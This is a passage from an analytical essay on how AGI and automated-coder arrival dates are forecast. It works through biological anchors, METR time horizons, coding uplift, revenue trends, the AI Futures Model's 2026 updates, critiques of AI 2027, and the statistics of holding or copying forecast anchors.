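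Forecasts from fuller models moved by similar amounts. In 2023, Davidson published a version that allowed AI to speed up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander thinks self-improvement had barely begun to matter by early 2026, so he attributes the original forecast being too late mainly to its growth rates.

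Cotra herself had pointed out the weak input, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained about this in passing while arguing that the forecast depended on the falling price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the use of single values for the price and algorithm trends. With a range of possible values, the model would have given a probability higher than 8% for arrival by 2030. Hobbhahn's own adaptation of the model had a median of 2036.

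Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and computation had remained a useful measure of progress. But Yudkowsky had also expected AGI well before 2050, reasoning that researchers would look for faster routes if deep learning proved slow, and Alexander thinks he was right about the date.

### What an analogy can justify

The retrospective tested the growth rates far more severely than the biological comparisons. Alexander finds that the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it feels as if it still has to go, but the latter is only an impression. He also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the weights, but all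 six anchors could still be wrong in the same direction. Crox's date of 2030 is close to other current forecasts, but this does not confirm the requirement, because AGI has not arrived and those forecasts could be wrong too.

Effective compute has probably already passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP. Growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, it would have done so in about 2025. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, which is evidence against that anchor, though it had only 5% of the weight. If growth continued at that rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029, the medium one in 2031 and the long one in 2034. Each date that passes without transformative AI should shift weight towards the higher anchors, or towards the view that something other than computation is missing.

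Alexander already rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours. That seems premature, because the length of task a system can complete is different from the amount of experience it needs in training before it gets feedback. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback. If models trained this way can do long tasks, that is some evidence that short horizons are enough.

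An analogy with the brain can therefore justify a soft threshold anchor several orders of magnitude wide, but a narrow one would also need evidence that machines and animals reach similar abilities at similar levels of computation. In 2020, even a perfect estimate of the computation required would have given a date that was off by about a decade, because the trend used with it was wrong.

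## Anchoring on measured AI performance

Instead of comparing machines with brains, a forecaster can measure what AI systems do today and extend the trend. This takes three numbers: the present value of some measure, its growth rate, and the level that would mark arrival. If the measure doubles every D months, then

wait in months = D × log₂(arrival level / present value)

The logarithm counts the doublings left before arrival. Overstating the present value or understating the arrival level by a factor of two makes the forecast date one doubling time (D months) too early. An error in D affects every remaining doubling, so it shifts the date more when arrival is many doublings away. The present value and the past growth rate can come from data, but nobody has observed the arrival level, so forecasters have to estimate this threshold anchor.

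The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, simulates the growth of effective compute and needs a figure for how much of it an Automated Coder (AC) would require. At first the group derived that figure from time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI developer.

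| Anchor | What people have measured | What the forecaster has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Success rates on test tasks of known or estimated length | The length that corresponds to AC, and whether growth will speed up |
| Coding uplift | Engineers' own reports, and one study with much lower results | Which evidence to believe about the present, and the uplift at AC |
| Revenue | The leading developer's sales, and how they have risen with AI test scores | The revenue at AC, and how soon growth will slow |

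### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on a large set of tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to do it. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a figure of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic released in April 2026.

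Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 80% horizon needed for AC at 125 years in the December 2025 model. Kokotajlo put it at three years, then lowered it to one year in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's figure lies on an extension of METR's scale that can't be checked directly, because METR can't time people on a task that takes 125 years.

The 125-fold gap between Lifland's requirement and Kokotajlo's later one is about seven doublings. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. If growth stays exponential at those rates, seven doublings take 28 or 31 months, so the gap moves the forecast date by only about two and a half years.

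The table gives the full wait from a horizon of 4 hours, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required for AC | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 | 36 months | 40 months | 49 months |
| 3 years | 10.6 | 42 months | 47 months | 58 months |
| 125 years | 15.9 | 64 months | 72 months | 88 months |

Kokotajlo's two changes in April reduce his figure from 58 months to 36. Changing only the doubling time would have reduced it to 42, so the growth rate accounts for more of the difference than the requirement does. The group adopted the faster rate because METR had published a new version of its measurements with a steeper trend, newly tested systems had kept to that trend, and the group had reanalysed the older data.

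Counting from April 2026, AC would arrive in spring 2029 if it requires a one-year time horizon and the horizon doubles every 4 months, which are Kokotajlo's values. With Lifland's values, a 125-year horizon and a 4.5-month doubling time, it would arrive in spring 2032. Their published medians were earlier, mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, partly because the AI Futures Model allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially.

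### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue that if a future AI system outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than exponentially.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to explain how this could happen. Performance on a task rises with the time spent on it, for both people and AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system starts 10 points ahead because it can produce a lot at once, and that a person gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains half a point an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours, and that crossing point is the time horizon. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, the person needs 100 hours, and if it gains 0.99, the person needs 1,000. Once the AI gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up. Steady improvement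 in the AI's hourly gain therefore makes the horizon grow faster and faster until it is infinite.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model objected that any AI system is finite, so its horizon must be finite too. Chess programs, for example, have been far better than people for years but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Performance also doesn't rise in a straight line, because extra computing time usually brings smaller and smaller gains until it brings none.

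Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were too simple, but said that curved ones lead to the same conclusion. Another commenter defended the idea of an infinite horizon by comparing people with field mice. People can do things in an hour that a mouse could never do, and the commenter argued that a future AI system could surpass people in the same way.

AC does not require an infinite horizon, even though the mouse comparison makes the idea of one understandable. Software companies employ engineers to do work that people can finish, so an AI system could replace them while its horizon was still finite. The argument about infinity also does not establish whether horizon growth speeds up before AC or long after it, and only a speed-up before AC would change the forecast.

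The physicist proposed instead keeping the plain exponential and lowering the required horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software has done ten years of it, so an 80% horizon of ten years would be superhuman. The commenter thought that even one month might be enough. A horizon that starts at 4 hours and doubles every 4 months reaches one month of work after about 22 months and ten years of work after about 49. Kokotajlo called this approach reasonable, and the AI Futures Model has a setting for it.

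If growth does speed up, the requirement matters much less. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year after about 24 months, 125 years after about 33, and infinity after 40. The gap between the one-year and 125-year requirements shrinks from 28 months to about 8.

The data do not yet show which pattern is right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's measurements of 20 November 2026 imply a doubling time of 3.6 months. A fall from 4 months to 3.6 would match one step of 10%, but METR had also changed its tasks, which alone could shift the estimate by that much.

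### How firm the horizon measurements are

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best systems could do almost all the tasks it then had. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. If those estimates are twice the true lengths, a forecast based on them is too early by one doubling time.

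Faisal reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A forecaster should not put that figure straight into the calculation above, because METR's best-known figures are for 50% success and the requirements for AC are for 80%. A system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

The horizon also depends on which tasks people choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's set. Its author had expected it to be only 4 times longer. The author also thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies than on METR's set.

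Naam finds a much larger shortfall. From data OpenAI and Google published about their own work, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. Among the systems METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional ECI points. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

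The different success rates may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible for any system, whatever their length. A system then has to complete 59% of the possible requests to succeed on 50% of all requests, and 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80%. Impossible requests therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Naam tried to correct for them in OpenAI's data but concedes that the correction is uncertain.

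If real work is harder by a constant factor, the forecaster can allow for this by requiring a longer time horizon. A factor of 33 adds about five doublings, or 20 months at 4 months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, no fixed requirement can correct the forecast, because it extrapolates the trend on test tasks, which differs from the trend on real work.

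Some of what software engineers do may not resemble the test tasks at all. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six systems on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Neither test was mainly about coding, so both are more direct evidence about AGI than about AC.

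METR's figures may be too low. A commenter on the AI Futures Model pointed out that METR originally ran most systems with only basic software tools. The same systems might complete longer tasks with better tools for splitting up a project and checking each part. One of the model's authors replied that METR had since tried other tools and was somewhat more confident in its results, but that it would be sensible to lower the requirement a little for this reason, which the group had not done.

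### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo's simple calculation, described earlier, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months and puts AC about 21 months away. On this path, uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, so the forecaster has several chances to notice if the trend fails.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC, counting from mid-August 2026 |
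|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | **32** | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | **3.5 months** | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| **1.2** | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| **4** | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Present uplift has the largest effect here, and the evidence about it conflicts. METR's study of software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research and development, which suggests a higher number for coding alone. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise among these estimates. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and using that value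 would put AC 44 months away.

Kokotajlo's growth rate also comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with a system released in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend in capabilities, so the AI Futures Project used the later date at which the trend would have reached that level, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt both thought growth was slower than the 3.5-month estimate implied.

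Employees of an AI company may well exaggerate how much its products help them. Exaggeration by a constant factor would distort the present value but not the growth rate. If staff had reported three times the true excess over 1 in both surveys, real uplift would have risen from 1.08 to 2, and the excess would still have doubled every two months. A bigger problem is that the two surveys differ. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in respondents or in the type of average.

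Newer figures from the company are even higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used its best unreleased system in autumn 2026 estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These figures came from informal polls and interviews and covered all kinds of work. Someone who entered 12 as the present uplift would forecast AC in about four months.

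The arrival level is easier to interpret than a horizon of so many years, but a reader commenting on the August update pointed out a weakness. An uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, while AC depends on what AI can do without people. If AI did 95% of coding instantly but could not do the other 5%, engineers would work 20 times faster, yet the AI would never finish anything alone.

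The AI Futures Model assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do every coding task. The share of tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of capability. The authors consider it unrealistic that people will always be better than AI at some important coding tasks. That may be right, but an uplift of 20 is not evidence that the last few tasks are close to automation.

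Halstead also questions whether the trend will continue. Poor judgement about what is true, or failure to do what users want, may limit AI systems more than a lack of narrow technical skill does. If those problems improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could stop growing at its present rate well before it reaches 20.

### Revenue

The revenue anchor assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI, so that revenue tracks capability. The AI Futures Project found that the annualized revenue of the leading AI model developer (excluding chip makers such as Nvidia) had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It then guessed how much revenue the leading developer would have when AC arrives.

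In August, ECI was rising by 15 points a year, so this relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. Anthropic had grown that fast for several years but could not do so for much longer, because four more years at that rate would take its revenue from $10 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. The authors assume that growth has already slowed to between five and seven times a year.

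Suppose, purely for illustration, that AC corresponds to ten times present revenue. Revenue would reach that level in 12 months if it grew tenfold a year, and in about 15 if it grew sixfold. If AC corresponds to a hundred times present revenue, it would take 24 and 31 months. Because revenue grows so fast, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 12 to 15 months.

Linking revenue to ECI instead of to the calendar lets the forecast respond if developers build fewer data centres, or if AI speeds up AI research. But the link between revenue and ECI may not hold, because a company can raise its revenue without better AI by using more of its computing power to serve customers and less to train new systems. Its profit margin on that service can also change. The authors acknowledge both problems and say they allowed for them only by intuition when choosing their parameters.

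### From the anchors to the full model

In the AI Futures Model, all three anchors help set the level of effective compute at which AC arrives. The part of the model that combines the work of engineers and AI systems into total coding labor has three free parameters. Present uplift fixes one. The second describes how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, which determines whether AI takes them over gradually or nearly all at once. The third is the capability level at which AC arrives.

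With the time horizon or revenue anchor, the forecaster extends the chosen trend to the arrival level and enters the corresponding capability directly. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters the current doubling time of the excess, and the rest of the calibration determines the capability level for AC. The uplift at AC is then calculated, with a median of 32. Kokotajlo uses 20 in the simple calculation because a company can apply AI to coding less efficiently than it applies people, a difference that is not included in the full model.

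The August version also corrected a mistake in how the model learned from past data. Earlier versions assumed that AI had not yet noticeably sped up AI research. If it had, effective compute had grown faster than those versions assumed, and the observed rise in time horizons had required more of it. The earlier versions therefore overestimated how much each further increase in effective compute would lengthen the horizon, and predicted AC too early.

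Another group of parameters describes research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. These parameters affect how much AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Lifland raised his median estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from another group's tests. Halstead chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his at 3. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing their parameters, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

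Each author weights the three anchors, and uplift gets the most weight. They favor uplift because the level that corresponds to AC is clearer for it than for the others, and because the excess grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizon does. They accept that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

The second reason is the better one. In the formula at the start of this section, an error in the present value shifts the forecast date as much as a proportional error in the arrival level. Moving the required time horizon from 1 year to 125 changes the date by 28 months, assuming plain exponential growth. Moving present uplift from 1.2 to 4, both values taken from studies or surveys, changes it by 20 months, and starting from 1.04 instead changes it by 31. So the uplift anchor is about as uncertain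 at its starting point as the time horizon anchor is at its end. The uplift anchor's advantage is that better studies could reduce this uncertainty soon, whereas nobody can measure the horizon at AC until AC exists.

### The November update

In August the three anchors gave similar dates for AC. Three months later the group changed both its main measure and its main milestone. It did so because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an eleven-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

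METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Their August forecasts had put the probability of a pace that high by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. A pace 1.7 times the old one implies a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which does not grow when people work faster.

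They then forecast when their new main milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive. Most of their methods still extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that they count as arrival.

| What the group extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of labor uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
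| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of these depend to some extent on evidence from Anthropic that outsiders can't fully check. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased systems raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that, with public systems alone, it had been defensible to see a step up at Mythos Preview followed by steady growth.

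Naam argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If AI accounts for 40% of the extra 0.9 instead of 80%, AI alone would raise the pace to only about 1.4.

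Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the same findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic says it will have reached "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already passed this point. The threshold is precise because it is a rate of progress, but using it to date AGI would still require an estimate of how much more progress AGI needs.

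The earliest date in the table, February 2027, comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. Most simulations that matched a pace of 1.7 by November needed AI with better research taste than the group's simple extrapolation assumes, and most also had AI speeding up research very quickly. When the group also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the two points together implied slower growth than the November requirement alone.

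## The objection that fixed anchors presuppose the answer

A timeline forecast is meant to estimate when AGI is likely to arrive, but a forecaster who starts by fixing a 50% chance by 2050 has answered that question before calculating anything. The finished curve can only reproduce that assumption. If the forecaster also refuses to move the anchor, nothing that happens in AI over the next two decades can change the forecast. Because AGI has never arrived, there is no track record that would reveal a badly chosen anchor, so forecasters can pick whichever value gives a date that feels right or that respected colleagues already believe.

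This objection combines four complaints, and an anchor can be open to one of them without being open to the rest:

- A year-probability anchor gives back the number that the forecaster put in.
- A hard anchor stays the same whatever the evidence shows.
- Forecasters may choose anchors because they produce an expected date.
- An anchor copied from somebody's published median adds no independent evidence.

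### Getting back the number that went in

In the invented case, every curve had a median of 2050 because the forecaster had fixed it there. With published forecasts, it can be harder to tell an input from a result. Halstead, for example, cut his model's probability that the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The AI Futures Project's August update lists his reasons, some of which favour an earlier date. Early results from another group suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He also expected more spending on AI hardware than he had in December 2025, when the project last updated the model's input data. His reasons for a later date were that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems might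 delay AC, and that he wanted to allow for unknown problems. He put no number on any of these reasons, so nobody else can reconstruct how they add up to a cut of about ten points.

The cut is larger than it looks. Going from 70% to 60% requires evidence of about 1.6 to 1 against arrival by 2030, and going from 90% to 80% requires evidence of 2.25 to 1 against arrival by 2035. If AC has not arrived by January 2030, the cut also lowers the chance he should give it of arriving within the next five years, from two in three under the simulation to one in two under his adjusted figures.

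The model contributed nothing to Halstead's 60% and 80% if he would have given those numbers without it, but it moved him a long way if he would otherwise have said 40% and 60%. In either case, the simulation determines how the probability is spread within each period. It also supplies most of his forecast for what follows AC, though he adjusted that part by hand. He limited the time from AC to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, drawing the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also made this step last at least six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulated futures.

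Overriding a model can be the right decision. In 2025, Lifland's model had a median of December 2028 for a milestone similar to AC, and he distrusted it enough to publish 2030 as his own median. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. But readers who see "60% by 2030" should know that it is Halstead's opinion after seeing a simulation that gave 70%.

### Keeping an anchor while the years pass

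Suppose the forecaster in the invented case has fixed 10% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2050. If 2030 ends without AGI, 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lie before the end of 2050, so the probability is now

(0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.444

or about 44%. To go on saying 50%, the forecaster needs evidence from elsewhere. The odds have fallen to 40 to 50, or 0.8 to 1, and bringing them back to even takes evidence that is 1.25 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as it is otherwise. More generally, if the forecaster gave a probability p for the later date and q for the earlier one, the evidence has to favour arrival by p/(p − q) to 1.

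Evidence of 1.25 to 1 is weak. A test result would provide it if the result had a 50% chance of occurring in futures where AGI arrives by 2050 and a 40% chance in the others. Someone who still says 50% in 2031 may therefore be right, but it is a mistake to say so without checking whether evidence that strong has appeared. A hard anchor would also keep the forecast at 50% if developments up to 2030 favoured arrival by 2050 at 4 to 1, when the probability should rise to 76%.

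A forecaster needs more evidence to justify the anchor the longer they hold it. The table uses the Weibull curve through the same two anchors.

| No AGI by the end of | Chance by 2050 after updating | Total evidence needed to stay at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 44% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 2040 | 26% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2045 | 14% | 6 to 1 |
| 2049 | 3% | over 30 to 1 |

At the end of 2049, a forecaster with a hard anchor has to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within twelve months, even if the only new evidence since 2026 is that it has not arrived.

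By contrast, a forecaster can say "50% within the next 24 years" every year without contradiction if the hazard is constant and known. The median then moves from 2050 to 2054 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. If the forecaster is unsure of the hazard, as in Davidson's framework, each year without AGI should lower the estimated hazard a little and lengthen the median wait.

### The dispute over AI 2027

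In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, together with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One critic objected that turning the authors' intuitions into numbers, and the numbers into a model, did not make the intuitions more likely to be correct. For example, the authors guessed that a later step in the scenario would take 2 to 15 years if only humans did the research. The critic asked why not 2 to 15 months, or 20 to 150 years, and argued that the same exercise with other people's guesses could produce 2047 or 2177.

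The most detailed critique came from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its author, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, concentrated on a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight. On this curve, the time horizon of AI systems starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

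T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]/α

This never exceeds T/α, which here is 45 months, however large n is. The starting horizon and the horizon required for a superhuman coder affect only n, so changing them cannot move the date beyond that limit.

The table shows this calculation for the two requirements the forecasters used, 1.5 months and 10 years, and for an absurdly low starting point. The calculation leaves out the model's other steps, such as AI speeding up research.

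| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Doublings | Wait on the AI 2027 curve | Wait with a constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 45 months | 234 months |

A starting point 60 billion times lower delays the date by only eight months on this curve, compared with more than 13 years on a plain exponential. The date therefore depends little on the measured ability of present systems and heavily on the 10% figure, which the authors chose without much explanation and at first treated as certain.

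titotal reports what happened when a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035, whereas the forecasters' own medians had been 2027 and 2028. So the charge that the shape forces an early date is correct for this one curve. The forecast as a whole did respond to its starting point, because more than half the weight was on other curves.

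The forecasters defended the curve by arguing that going from week-long to year-long tasks takes fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, and that progress had recently sped up. titotal found the argument about skills underdeveloped, and replied that a speed-up does not favour this formula over any other accelerating one. To show this, he fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust, but he endorsed none of them.

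| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's formula, but with each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's formula, with one forecaster's central inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

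Later data ruled out the two fastest curves, which required a horizon of about 250 working hours by mid-2026. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. METR's long-run exponential looks too slow, since doubling every seven months from 15 minutes would have given only about an hour by then. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. One more year of data was therefore enough to distinguish between some of the curves that could not be told apart in early 2025.

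The complaint about tuning applies more directly to the model's second method. In the write-up, the authors guessed the ceiling of an S-shaped curve and fitted it to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human performance. titotal found that the simulation did not use the result, because each forecaster had entered a date range by hand. The fitted curve gave an 80% confidence range of early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

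Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to make the write-up clearer, but defended the method. They saw nothing wrong with adjusting a fitted date by judgement. They admitted their accelerating formula was "fairly arbitrary", but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also argued that a model has to include important factors even when nobody has data on them. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data.

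A commenter on the critique was less satisfied with the defence. The commenter had the impression that the authors had tuned the technical details to support what they already believed, and thought that with a function this sensitive "you might as well draw the graph by hand". The commenter still gave weight to the authors' intuitions, because they had a good record of predictions about AI, but objected to presenting an intuition as though it were the extrapolation of a trend. Another critic, who had modified the code, argued that two accelerating terms determined the headline date almost entirely. This critic thought that a forecaster with no prior commitment to that date would have told readers so prominently.

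Lifland acknowledged that he had tried not to fit the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had made his own timelines first shorter and then longer, and that his co-author Kokotajlo had moved his median later, to 2028, in large part because of the model. If so, the model did more than restate their intuitions. But an arbitrary formula can also change people's minds, and the formula's limit of 45 months was not an observed value.

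### The suspicion that biological anchors were tuned

Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blames the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used the correct rate, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable again. The commenter accused her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceiving anyone.

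As evidence, the commenter pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timeline, as others around her were doing, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Joe Carlsmith, whose report for Open Philanthropy had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, also revised his estimate in the direction opinion had moved. However, both revisions came before the release of ChatGPT, which caused the largest shift in opinion.

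Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less suspicious. He said that Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little room to choose a different value, and that even rounding the study's figure in the other direction would have left the forecast far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start.

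Both points can be checked roughly. Cotra's report also mentions an older survey of progress in six fields, from which a colleague took halving times of 13 to 36 months. If physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year, as she and Davidson expected, and her limits on growth are removed, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 17 years from 2020 with the shorter halving time and 22 with the longer. So her choice of algorithm input alone could move the date by about five years. Choosing between short and long training horizons could move it by another nine or so at the growth rate she expected. Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of around 2030.

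One objection to that exercise was that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that they start with an intuition and choose parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had shifted his own intuitions. He accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and says that intuitions play a central role in his work too.

The inputs thus left Cotra enough freedom to reach a respectable date, but this does not show that Cotra used it that way. An honest forecaster and a biased one could publish the same spreadsheet, and guessing at motives is a poor way to tell them apart because a critic can invent a motive for any date. Precautions such as setting inputs before seeing the results would be better evidence.

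### Copied medians and shared guesses

A forecaster who anchors on a published median also needs to know where the publisher got it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's position around 2020 centred on Cotra's median of 30 years, and that this view influenced which research received money. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that this median fairly summarised the organisation's view. The commenter doubted that it had much effect on technical grants, but thought that some communities had deferred to it heavily because they respected the people who held it. The commenter added that Yudkowsky's followers defer to him in the same way, and that both groups underestimate how much they do it.

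When forecasters copy the same source, weak evidence can look overwhelming. Suppose one report favors AGI arriving by 2050 with evidence of 3 to 1, and five people read it and adopt its median. Someone who starts at even odds and learns of all five forecasts should end at 75%, because there is still only one report. If they treated the five forecasts as independent, they would multiply 3 to 1 by itself five times, getting 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

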